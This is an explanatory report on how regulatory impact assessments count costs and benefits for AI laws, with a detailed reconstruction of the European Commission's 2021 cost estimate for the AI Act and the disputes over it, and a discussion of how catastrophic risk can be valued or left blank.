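# How impact assessments for AI laws count costs and treat catastrophic risk

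## What impact assessments count and how they can treat catastrophe

An impact assessment is an official document that compares the expected costs and benefits of a proposed law or rule with those of alternatives, usually including doing nothing. Governments have long prepared them for rules on car safety and air pollution. More recently, they have prepared impact assessments, or similar but narrower documents, for rules on artificial intelligence, such as the European Union's AI Act, California's rules on automated decisions, and US federal rules on AI reporting and chip exports. Some of these measures aim partly at catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Analysts cannot look up how often AI causes such harm, so the risk is hard to assess with a method that depends on estimates.

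Usually, the body that proposes a measure also writes its assessment, and a second body, often within the same government, checks the evidence. The most important readers are the ministers, commissioners, agency heads and legislators who decide whether to adopt the measure and in what form. In the United States, judges also read the analysis when someone challenges a rule in court. An assessment informs the decision but does not settle it. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) defends cost-benefit analysis but concedes that successive US administrations issued favoured rules without adequate analysis.

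### The kinds of document

People use "impact assessment" loosely, for documents that measure quite different things.

| Kind of document | Whose costs it covers | Must it count benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost-benefit appraisal | Everyone the rule affects | Yes, in money where possible |
| Compliance-cost study | Regulated firms | No |
| Fiscal analysis | The government itself | No |
| Macroeconomic study | A whole state or national economy | Depends on the law behind it |
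| Paperwork estimate | Whoever must supply the information | No |

In a full appraisal, the analyst first has to decide which effects are costs and which are benefits. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, recommends counting the inputs a rule demands, such as labour and equipment, as costs, whoever pays for them, and the outcomes, such as fewer deaths or illnesses, as benefits. If a new safety tool also saves a firm money, the analyst subtracts the saving from total costs instead of adding it to total benefits. The net figure is the same either way, but comparing total costs across several rules requires classifying effects consistently.

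A compliance-cost study estimates what regulated firms spend to meet the requirements, including the administrative burden of documentation and reporting. The European Commission usually estimates that burden with the standard cost model, which multiplies hours by wages. Because a compliance-cost study leaves out benefits, it cannot show whether the rule is worth having, even if every figure in it is right.

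Fiscal analyses are even narrower. If a bill required five AI developers to spend $20 million a year each on safety tests and gave a state office two new staff at a cost of $300,000, its fiscal analysis would show only the $300,000. At the federal level, the Congressional Budget Office prepares these analyses. The law requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves (CBO 2026).

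A macroeconomic study uses a model of the whole economy to estimate how compliance spending affects output, jobs and investment over several years. A compliance-cost study treats the fees that firms pay to auditors only as a cost, but a macroeconomic study also treats them as the auditors' income, so the same spending can produce job losses in one industry and gains in another. Paperwork estimates cover the hours and money that people spend supplying information required by a US federal rule. For an export rule, they include the time a chip seller takes to apply for a licence, but not the sale it loses if officials refuse the licence.

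### The duties that produce them

In the EU, the duty to assess impacts rests on the Commission's own Better Regulation Guidelines, which set requirements for impact assessments, consultation and later evaluation, according to *Speed Over Substance* (Saravakos, 2026). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board provides independent quality control, and according to the think tank Bruegel, the EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council, also examine the assessments. A unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) writes an initial appraisal of each assessment for parliamentary committees. Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments to a proposal only when they think it appropriate and necessary.

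The Commission often proposes laws without an impact assessment. Of 80 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure since December 2024, 18 came with one, according to parliamentary figures that the environmental law group ClientEarth (2026) quotes. The European Ombudsman has examined complaints about three measures, on corporate due diligence, migrant smuggling and farm policy, for which the Commission cited urgency and skipped the assessment. Even when the Commission does an assessment, it may lack figures. Saravakos, writing for a network of free-market think tanks, reports that about 61% of the assessments for directives issued from 2022 to 2024 assessed financial or administrative costs. In April 2026 the Commission put forward a reform. Its factsheet, *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026), promises to assess more initiatives, make assessments more proportionate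 and set clear requirements for urgent procedures. Civil society groups fear that the reform will make it easier to skip assessments. The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026), published in September, still treats the reform as a plan.

British departments write their own impact assessments under the government's Better Regulation Framework, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, examines them. The committee comments on how well the department has supported its case, not on the merits of the policy. Since September 2023, departments have prepared an options assessment early on and a full impact assessment for regulations with significant effects. The committee can give a red rating for a weak rationale, a poor set of options or a poorly justified choice among them. Under the previous framework, in force when the government published its AI white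 paper in March 2023, the committee could give an impact assessment a red rating only for its estimate of direct costs to business or its treatment of small firms. A thin account of benefits could draw criticism but could not by itself lead to a red rating.

California law requires agencies that write regulations, but not legislators who write bills, to assess economic impact. An agency that expects a regulation to have an economic impact above $50 million in any 12-month period, up to a year after full implementation, must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment (SRIA). The state's standard form, completed in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, separates effects on the economy from effects on public budgets. Under the form's heading on benefits, a dollar value is described as "not specifically required by rulemaking law, but encouraged".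 For bills, committee staff prepare a fiscal analysis.

US federal agencies must compare the costs and benefits of their rules mainly because presidents have ordered them to. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules, does not require the comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2022) traces the requirement primarily to Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Agencies write the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews it. A rule needs a full analysis if it will have an annual effect of $100 million or more, or if it will materially harm a sector of the economy or another public interest listed in the order. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) still uses the $100 million threshold, and its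 *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers for agencies, explains that benefits, costs or transfers can each reach it alone. A rule that costs a handful of AI developers a few million dollars a year may therefore never get a full analysis unless officials are already willing to put a large value on its benefits. The Paperwork Reduction Act separately requires an estimate of the paperwork burden, even for small rules.

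The guidance for the analysis, Circular A-4 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has changed twice since 2023. The Biden administration's revision set a default discount rate of 2%, allowed analysts to give more weight to effects on poorer people, and recommended a global perspective, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025, the White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14192, which told OMB to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, and Legis1, summarising a congressional report, adds that the total cost of new rules must be well below zero. Fraas and colleagues note that the total-cost test compares costs with cost savings and leaves out benefits. An October 2025 memo dropped the analysis for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly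 unlawful.

Executive Order 12866 nonetheless remains in effect, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends its review to independent agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission. As late as November 2026, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, excerpted an essay calling for an exemption from the analysis that OIRA requires. So a US agency that wrote an AI safety rule today would have to make two calculations, and a lower chance of catastrophe could count in the rule's favor in only one of them.

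All of these duties begin only once somebody has proposed an action. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) argues that this, more than any flaw in the arithmetic, explains why cost-benefit analysis has had so little to do with catastrophic risk in the United States. OIRA can restrain an agency that does too much, but nobody has to analyse a decision to do nothing, which is the likelier mistake with catastrophes. Livermore rejects as a caricature the view that agencies always regulate as much as their powers allow. If they did, restraining them would be enough, and the argument would fail. He proposes that OIRA lead a regular search for worthwhile measures against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI.

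### From baseline to net present value

OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, lists the steps in order: describe the need for action, define the baseline, choose a time horizon and a range of alternatives, identify the consequences, express them in money where possible, and discount the later ones.

The baseline is the situation expected without the new rule. If three of five developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, a law that requires all five to test adds cost and safety only at the other two. Robinson advises analysts to separate what an agency's decision changes from what a statute had already required, because combining them misleads anyone judging the decision.

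Discounting converts later amounts into today's value, on the view that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar later. With a rate r, an amount that arrives in t years is divided by (1 + r) to the power t. Net present value is the sum of these converted amounts, benefits minus costs:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The discount rate can determine whether a rule shows a net benefit or a net cost. A hypothetical rule that costs $75 million immediately and yields $10 million a year for ten years has a net present value of about +$10 million at 3% and about −$5 million at 7%. The 2003 circular calls for both rates, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms, so an agency would have to report both results. The gap widens over long periods. A benefit of $100 million that arrives in 50 years is worth $37 million today at 2%, $23 million at 3% and $3.4 million at 7%. Livermore lists this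 effect among the reasons steps against distant catastrophes can look nearly worthless.

Impact assessments put a monetary value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which analysts derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people, saving ten expected lives a year, though nobody can identify whose. If each person would pay $100 for that reduction, together they would pay $100 million, or $10 million for each expected death avoided. The value of a statistical life in this hypothetical example is therefore $10 million, which is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for dying.

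The same arithmetic applies to a single event with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that would kill all million people together. Preventing it also saves ten expected lives a year, so the method gives it the same $100 million. Counting expected lives does not capture the difference between about ten people dying every year, as in the first case, and almost every year passing with no deaths until one year brings a million. Livermore sees a further gap. If a catastrophe killed everyone, adding up the statistical lives of the people then alive would leave out everyone who could have come after them.

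### Four treatments of catastrophic harm

An assessment can leave catastrophic harm out, mention it, put a limit on it or put a value on it. A hypothetical rule illustrates how each choice affects the totals. It would require developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The rule would cost $40 million a year and prevent $5 million a year in losses from minor security incidents.

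The first version of the assessment lists the testing costs and the minor incidents, reports a net result of −$35 million, and does not mention a biological attack.

In the second, the authors explain in a paragraph that the rule may also make an engineered pandemic less likely, but that they could not quantify this effect. The printed result is still −$35 million.

A bounded treatment gives a threshold or a limit. An assessment's authors may report that the rule covers only models that could contribute to more than 100 deaths. This threshold defines which harms are in scope but not how likely they are, so it does not change the total. Or the authors may conclude that the rule cannot cut the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by more than one in a million. This limit caps the benefit at one expected life a year, or $10 million, so the net result lies between −$35 million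 and −$25 million.

Finally, an assessment can put a dollar value on the harm. In this version, the authors estimate that the rule cuts the yearly chance of the same attack by one in 100,000. They value the ten lives this is expected to save at $10 million each, which brings the result to +$65 million. The rule, its costs and the kind of disaster are the same in all four versions. The result changes from a loss to a gain because of a single probability, which is also the figure with the least evidence behind it.

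### Why a blank is not a zero

The second version leaves the value of preventing a pandemic blank because it could not be estimated, not because it is zero. The result is therefore −$35 million plus an unknown amount, but the unknown amount is lost when somebody copies only the total into a summary. The rule is worth having if that amount exceeds $35 million a year, and break-even analysis is a way to judge how plausible that is. Costs can be blank too. If the tests delay a useful medical model and the cost of the delay could not be estimated, the true result may be worse than the printed one. A blank cell is no more reason to assume a large benefit than to assume zero.

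In practice, effects left blank are still often treated as zero, and blanks are common. Robinson notes that the analyses of some major US rules contain no quantified benefits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a monetary value on the health effects of a rule on emissions from gas turbines, citing uncertainty in its air-quality modelling and in the valuation of early deaths. Fraas and colleagues object that the analysis now gives a figure for businesses' savings but none for the health benefits given up. Their argument is stronger than the agency's, because such uncertainty is normally a reason to give a range, and the agency had published such estimates for some 30 years. The case for a blank is stronger for an AI catastrophe, because no record of past events narrows the range. For the invented rule above, it might run from a few thousand dollars a year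 to many billions, which is too wide to help a minister choose between options.

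## How the European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and published its impact assessment the same day. The draft law banned a few practices and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a machine. Companies selling these systems would have to check their training data, keep technical documentation, tell buyers what the system can do and where it fails, allow for human oversight, and make sure the system is accurate and robust.

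In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), staff compared five ways of applying requirements like these.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Compliance cost in 2025 | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meet the requirements only if they want a voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2 | Obey separate laws for particular uses, such as deepfakes | No estimate | No estimate |
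| 3 | Meet the requirements for every high-risk system | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | As option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion with the codes | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4 | Meet the requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. Every figure in the table starts from an estimate for a single average AI system.

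### From staff hours to €500 million a year

The Commission took its cost estimate from a study it had commissioned from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used the standard cost model, a Dutch method for measuring administrative burdens. They split each requirement into tasks, took the time for each task from tables that the German government uses, and priced an hour at €32, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector. For instance, they allowed five hours for ensuring the quality of the training data and 28 for testing. They added the cost of any permanent staff or outside services that a requirement called for, such as a data officer spending 5% of the year on record-keeping.

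| Requirement | Staff hours | Added staff and services | Total | Did the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | – | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | 37 | €3,200 | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for buyers | 113 | – | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,900 | €7,764 | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | 79 | €8,200 | €10,733 | No |
| All five | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 | |

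The Commission left out accuracy and robustness because companies already have to make sure their products work. It left out human oversight because that cost falls mainly on the organisation using the system. The other three items add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It then applied a business-as-usual factor, assuming that companies would do about a third of this work without the law. That left €6,000–7,000 per system by 2025.

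To scale its estimate for one system up to the whole EU, the Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so compliance adds "roughly 4-5%" to that cost. The exact result is 3.5–4.1%, so the rounding slightly raises the estimate. Forecasts of EU investment in AI in 2025 ranged from €30 billion to €65 billion. The Commission took 4–5% of the higher figure, which gives a cost of about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. It expected no more than 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, which gives the €100–500 million in the table.

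Companies also have to prove that they comply. For most high-risk systems, the proposal required only an internal check by the company. An independent certifier, which EU law calls a notified body, would examine remote biometric identification systems and AI in products that already go through outside assessment. The Commission estimated that the certifier's review of a system's documents would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000–7,500, or 2–5% of the €170,000. It applied these percentages to 5% of the €65 billion and arrived at around €100 million.

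None of these totals include human oversight, although the Commission estimated that it would cost €5,000–8,000 a year for a user that needs it. €65 billion would pay for about 382,000 systems at €170,000 each, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. If each high-risk system had one user that had to oversee it, oversight would add €100–460 million a year, nearly as much as all the costs the Commission counted. Under Robinson's rule that analysts should count the inputs a regulation requires, whoever pays for them, the total should include this cost.

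### How the total responds to its assumptions

The calculation reduces to one line:

Total cost = AI investment × high-risk share × (compliance cost per system ÷ development cost per system)

With investment of €65 billion and a compliance cost of €6,500 per system, the annual total in millions of euros varies as follows.

| High-risk share | Average system costs €85,000 | €170,000 | €340,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
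| 5% | 250 | 120 | 60 |
| 10% | 500 | 250 | 120 |
| 15% | 750 | 370 | 190 |
| 35% | 1,740 | 870 | 430 |

The total rises in direct proportion to the high-risk share, which is also the least supported input. Commission staff wrote that they could not give a precise cost estimate because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. They reasoned only that such uses would be exceptional, and assumed a share of 5–15% on that basis.

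A lower development cost raises the total, because the same investment then pays for more systems and each needs its own documentation. The €170,000 figure also rests on little evidence. Renda and colleagues took it from the websites of three firms selling software and marketing services, which listed costs of $100,000–300,000 for a customised AI system. They also cited prices as low as $6,000, and a fixed compliance cost of €6,500 would more than double the price of a system that cheap.

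Renda and colleagues considered the exact figure secondary because they used €170,000 as a unit of account. Under their method, a €340,000 system counts as two units and costs twice as much to bring into compliance, so the total depends only on how much Europe invests. Moving along a row of the table would then leave the total unchanged. The Commission, however, wrote that most of the fixed costs arise again for every new application, which implies that the number of systems affects the total. Neither description fits all the tasks. Writing down a company's contact details takes about as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one, but testing takes longer for a complex system.

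### Why the supporting study arrived at a higher figure

Renda and colleagues counted all five requirements, which came to €29,277. That is 17% of €170,000, or 11% after they subtracted 36% for business as usual. If 10% of AI is high-risk, compliance in the EU would cost €347–726 million in 2025, depending on the investment forecast. On the higher forecast, they added €727 million for outside certification, for a total of €1.45 billion. The Commission's highest figure for compliance and verification together is about €600 million.

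Most of the gap comes from two choices by the Commission. First, it left out human oversight and robustness, which reduces the study's €726 million to about €267 million at the same 10% share. The second choice concerned certification. Renda and colleagues assumed that an outside body would examine and test every high-risk system, costing €16,800 where the product already undergoes such an assessment and €23,000 where it does not. The Commission's proposal required an outside examination for far fewer systems, so a lower figure was right. But the Commission also counted only the cost of reviewing documents and left out the cost of testing.

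The business-as-usual discount is mostly an assumption in both documents. Renda and colleagues ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they use data, and assumed that the best-prepared sector would save half the cost and the others would gradually catch up. These assumptions give an average discount of 9% in 2020 and 36% in 2025. Much of the increase comes from companies getting used to the new duties. This lowers the cost, but it is not work they would have done without the law.

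The Commission also seems to have applied part of this discount twice. In the study, 36% off all five requirements saves about €10,650 per system. The Commission first removed the accuracy and robustness item, worth €10,733, as something companies do anyway, and then took roughly another third off the rest. If accuracy and robustness are ordinary practice, that item alone accounts for the study's entire discount. The other three requirements would then cost €10,780, and the annual range would be about €210–620 million. The Commission could reply that the study worked out its discount by sector, not by task. It could also reply that makers of high-risk systems already take more care than average, a point it did make, though without a figure.

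### The €31 billion estimate

The press soon reported a far larger estimate from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the center's analyst Mueller put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

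*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the study's own team, argues that Mueller probably applied the study's 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and ignored what companies already do. The arithmetic supports this. The study's high forecast for all EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. That sum includes 2021, when the law was only a proposal. With a 10% share for high-risk systems and a discount for what companies already do, the study's own figures for the same five years total €2.4 billion.

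Mueller attributed the 17% figure to the Commission's impact assessment, which does not contain it. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson argued more generally that readers must treat the assessment and the study as separate sources, because the Commission had deliberately excluded some of the study's cost categories. They listed this among the points the Center had apparently missed.

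Mueller defended the estimate to Tech Monitor by calling the Commission's 10% arbitrary. The sectors in which the Act names high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy by value. CEPS and the Commission replied that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide on their admission, but not a chatbot that answers questions about the timetable. The 35% therefore does not measure the high-risk share, but Mueller is right that nobody had measured it, and Renda and colleagues had themselves called the true proportion unknown. On the study's figures, even a 35% share would give a cost of €2.5 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of Mueller's estimate.

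Mueller's reply on business as usual was sharper. He asked why companies need a law if they already make sure that their systems are accurate and robust. A Commission spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' good will. That is a fair defence of the law, but the Commission's total includes nothing for companies that don't already do this work. The requirement adds the full €10,733 for such a company, and it adds neither cost nor safety where the work is already being done.

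### Quality management systems

The proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees would spend €193,000–330,000 setting one up and certifying its first product, then €71,400 a year. The figures came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, and reflect experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 respondents at an expert workshop considered them the most realistic.

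The Commission's totals include none of this. Staff told WIRED, for its article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. Mueller, by contrast, warned of costs of up to €400,000 for a small business with turnover of €10 million. CEPS guessed that this figure was the sum of €330,000 and €71,400. If so, it applies to a company of 100 people, and the study gives €216,000–319,000 for a company of 50. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, changed Mueller's "up to" to "at least €400,000" in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), which asked for a substitute assessment.

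The objection behind the €400,000 figure is valid, although the figure itself is too high. In its assessment, the Commission argued that companies already have a quality management system if an outside body assesses their products, and it presumed that firms selling biometric identification have one too. Neither argument covers a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants. Such a firm would check its own compliance, but it would still need a quality management system. If 1,000 companies had to build one from scratch, they would spend a total of €193–330 million, which is comparable to the Commission's estimate of annual compliance costs for the entire EU.

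A Commission official went further, telling Tech Monitor that companies with a quality management system in place would face no additional costs. The study does not support that. It estimated that upgrading an existing system and certifying one product would cost €117,750–174,800, including €62,550 for information security measures that its authors expected to become best practice. The Commission's verification cost of €3,000–7,500 is also low because it covers only a certifier's review of one product's documents. The certifier audits the company's quality management system separately, and the Commission did not add that audit to its total.

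### Wages, legal advice and abandoned products

Voss also objected to the €32 wage, as had most experts at one of the study's workshops. Renda and colleagues replied that the critics worked in richer member states and that an EU average was a reasonable reference. An average over a whole sector is still a doubtful guide to the pay of people who build or certify AI. The three items the Commission counted are all staff time, so doubling the wage to €64 would double them to €12,000–14,000 per system. The top of the Commission's range would then be €1 billion a year, a serious correction but still far below €10.9 billion.

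Legal fees could matter more. Renda and colleagues left out external legal and consultancy advice because they could not estimate how much a company would need, though firms told them it was an important cost. They found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, so ten hours of advice would add €2,500–16,000 per system. The upper figure is more than twice the Commission's estimate of the entire compliance cost.

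The standard cost model also leaves out the products that companies decide not to build. Some smaller firms told the study team that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Renda and colleagues noted that this would lower the total compliance cost. A firm that abandons a product spends nothing on documenting it, but its customers lose whatever the product would have been worth to them. Voss asked why the assessment ignored such effects. ITIF also left them out of the Center's full report, as unquantifiable. Nor does the study estimate the cost of delays while a company waits for certification. Because of these omissions, the Commission's figures are a "theoretical maximum" only for the tasks on the list.

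### Whether an average system can stand for a frontier model

The €170,000 average came from prices far below the cost of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the investment behind one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, at €457 million, about 2,700 times that average.

The 2021 figures imply very different compliance costs for a model of this size. If compliance costs the same for every system, it would cost €6,000–7,000 for GPT-4, less than one specialist's monthly pay at the salaries The Future Society used. If it always costs 4–5% of development, it would cost €18–23 million, or about €79 million at the study's 17%.

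The Future Society's own estimate was about €1 million, or 0.22% of the investment. It covered five additional staff for a little over four months, an outside evaluation costing €161,000, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The group was arguing for stricter rules, and its percentage is low partly because it counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them. That choice does not affect the €1 million, but this figure is based on the duties in the draft adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023, which differed from the final law.

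Neither a fixed cost nor a fixed percentage is a reasonable guide for such a model. The Commission can hardly be blamed for not estimating the cost of duties on general-purpose models, since lawmakers added them later. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the law would apply only to products sold outright to end-users and would affect developers further up the chain indirectly. The estimate for the €170,000 system doesn't show whether those later duties are cheap or expensive.

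### Evidence since the Act became law

Five years after the estimate, nobody can compare it with what companies have spent to meet the high-risk duties, because those duties do not yet apply. When the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, the duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amended law postpones them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies have begun to prepare, but their preparation spending is an uncertain guide to the eventual cost, particularly while technical standards are incomplete.

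The 2021 figures have stayed in use. The UK government drew on them in 2023 when it estimated the costs of regulating AI in Britain, and Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in *AI Act*, repeated the Commission's conclusion that the law would leave most small and medium-sized firms unaffected. In March 2026, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reported an estimate by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so this cannot be a measurement of their cost. The figure equals the study's upper estimate for high-risk AI worldwide in 2025; the study's corresponding figure for the EU was €726 million. If it came from there, it overstates the European cost more than fourfold. The €31 billion in the headline also equals Mueller's five-year total.

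*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop, names human oversight as a recurring concern for companies. Human oversight is one of the two requirements that the Commission left out of its totals. Fifteen interviews are not enough to estimate its cost, but they are some evidence that the cost is not minor.

In its case for amending the AI Act, the Commission estimated that relief for small and mid-sized companies, including simpler technical documentation, should save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The European Commission (2025) also claims savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure includes changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it is of little use for assessing the AI Act. By comparison, in the 2021 estimate, high-risk compliance cost companies of all sizes a total of €100–500 million a year, of which documentation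 made up about 41%, or €40–200 million.

Companies cannot save more than they would have spent, so either the Commission now expects the Act to cost considerably more than it estimated in 2021, or it has overstated the savings. Growth in the AI market and changes to the Act could explain part of the difference, and the relief extends beyond documentation. The missing quality management systems could also explain part of it. At the study's figure of €71,400 a year each, maintaining about 3,150 of them would cost €225 million a year.

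## How the AI Act assessment treated benefits and severe harms

The European Commission estimated that companies would spend €100–500 million a year on compliance, but it gave no total for the benefits. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the costs in euros and describes the main benefits in four sentences. The Commission expected citizens to face fewer risks to their safety and rights, AI providers to gain legal certainty, companies using AI to win their customers' trust, and public authorities to find the rules easier to enforce.

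### What the Commission expected the law to achieve

Commission staff began by identifying six problems. AI can endanger people's safety, and it can violate their fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Authorities lack the powers and expertise to check AI systems. Businesses do not know how existing law applies to AI, public mistrust slows its adoption, and differing national rules could split the EU's single market.

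Staff turned these problems into four objectives: safe AI that respects rights, legal certainty, better enforcement, and a single market for trustworthy AI. Only the first is directly about preventing harm. The proposal's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, helps explain this emphasis because it allows laws that improve the internal market.

The evidence of harm was stronger for rights than for safety. For rights, staff cited court rulings and case studies. In one British case, a speech recognition system that looked for cheating in English tests for student visas reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. For safety, they mostly described possible failures, such as a self-driving car misreading an unusual road situation, or a medical scanner misdiagnosing patients unlike those in its training data. The main text contains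 no count of deaths or injuries. Staff conceded that robust evidence of harm was scarce because they lacked data and ways to monitor AI. They also cited a public consultation in which 83% of respondents called danger to safety an important or very important concern, but this is weak evidence of how often AI hurt anyone.

### How option 3+ won

Staff compared each option with a baseline of no new AI law. They graded the options on the four objectives, from no better than the baseline to much better. The one exception was option 4, which they called "effective" for the single market instead of giving it a grade on this scale. They then judged whether each option was worth its cost and proportionate.

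| Test | 1: voluntary label | 2: separate laws | 3: high-risk AI | 3+: high-risk AI and voluntary codes | 4: all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI that respects rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Effective |
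| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Option 4 did best on safety and rights but failed on cost. Options 3 and 3+ received the same grades except on the single market, where staff expected the voluntary codes in Option 3+ to build more trust. The staff admitted that nobody knew how many companies would adopt the codes.

Staff defined efficiency as the ratio of costs to benefits but had figures only for costs, so they reasoned about benefits without numbers. They argued that a voluntary scheme had to be cost-effective because companies would join only if it paid. They judged option 4 not cost-effective because most of the additional systems it would cover, such as industrial software, do not depend on public trust. They therefore weighed option 4's cost against trust and left avoided harm out of that comparison. They considered risk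 under proportionality, objecting that option 4 would burden systems that pose little or no risk.

The choice still implies rough limits on what the benefits were worth. By the Commission's totals, option 3, the narrower law, would cost €200–600 million a year including verification, and option 4, which would cover all AI, would cost €4–6 billion. Officials weighing only costs and benefits would choose option 3 if they valued its benefits at more than its cost, and the extra protection from option 4 at less than the additional €3.4–5.8 billion. These ranges are too wide to show whether 5%, 15% or 35% of AI systems should count as high-risk.

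### Two kinds of blank

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) includes a table of benefits from the draft assessment.

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| More trust in AI and more legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Wider use of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
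| More useful applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

A note under the table explains the two labels. "Not quantifiable" means that a figure is impossible to calculate, as with the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. "Not directly quantifiable" means that someone could in theory calculate a figure with far more data or many assumptions.

The example justifies the first label for rights, but the same row also covers safety. Officials can already put a monetary value on deaths by using the value of a statistical life. In 2021 nobody knew how many deaths the AI Act would prevent, but that is a lack of data, which the second label describes. The draft's cost table, by contrast, is detailed enough to include the €300 an hour that a company would pay to renew the audit of its quality management system.

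### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, reviewed this one twice. The responsible department submitted a draft on 18 November 2020, and the Board gave it a negative opinion after meeting on 16 December. The draft did not make clear how the law would fit with the planned liability rules, what each option contained, or how large the costs would be for the systems covered. The Board also asked the department to justify its choice of prohibited practices, define what would count as success, and explain how anyone could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and continually changing.

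The department submitted a new draft on 23 February 2021. In its second opinion, dated 22 March, the Board noted significant improvements and allowed the proposal to proceed. It still objected that the department had neither clearly justified its cost levels nor given their sources, and it asked for a detailed discussion of where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study. The request was reasonable, since the study's highest total for 2025 was more than twice the Commission's.

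The Board did not ask for an analysis of severe or low-probability harms in either opinion. Its request about identifying high risks came closest, but that concerned which systems belonged on the list, not how much harm they could do. It did not ask for a figure for any benefit either, and it noted the benefits table without objecting to the four blanks. Every request about figures in the published opinions concerned costs, so the department had little reason to work on the benefits, though the Board also sent it some technical comments that the opinions do not reproduce.

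### What the main text contains on severe harm

A search of the assessment's main text for words associated with catastrophic risk finds little.

| Term | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Nowhere |
| Existential | Nowhere |
| Systemic | Biases that poor data can reinforce |
| Large-scale | Mainly the scoring of citizens by public authorities and the spread of AI among businesses |
| General-purpose | AI as a "general-purpose technology", and the scoring of citizens across many areas of life |

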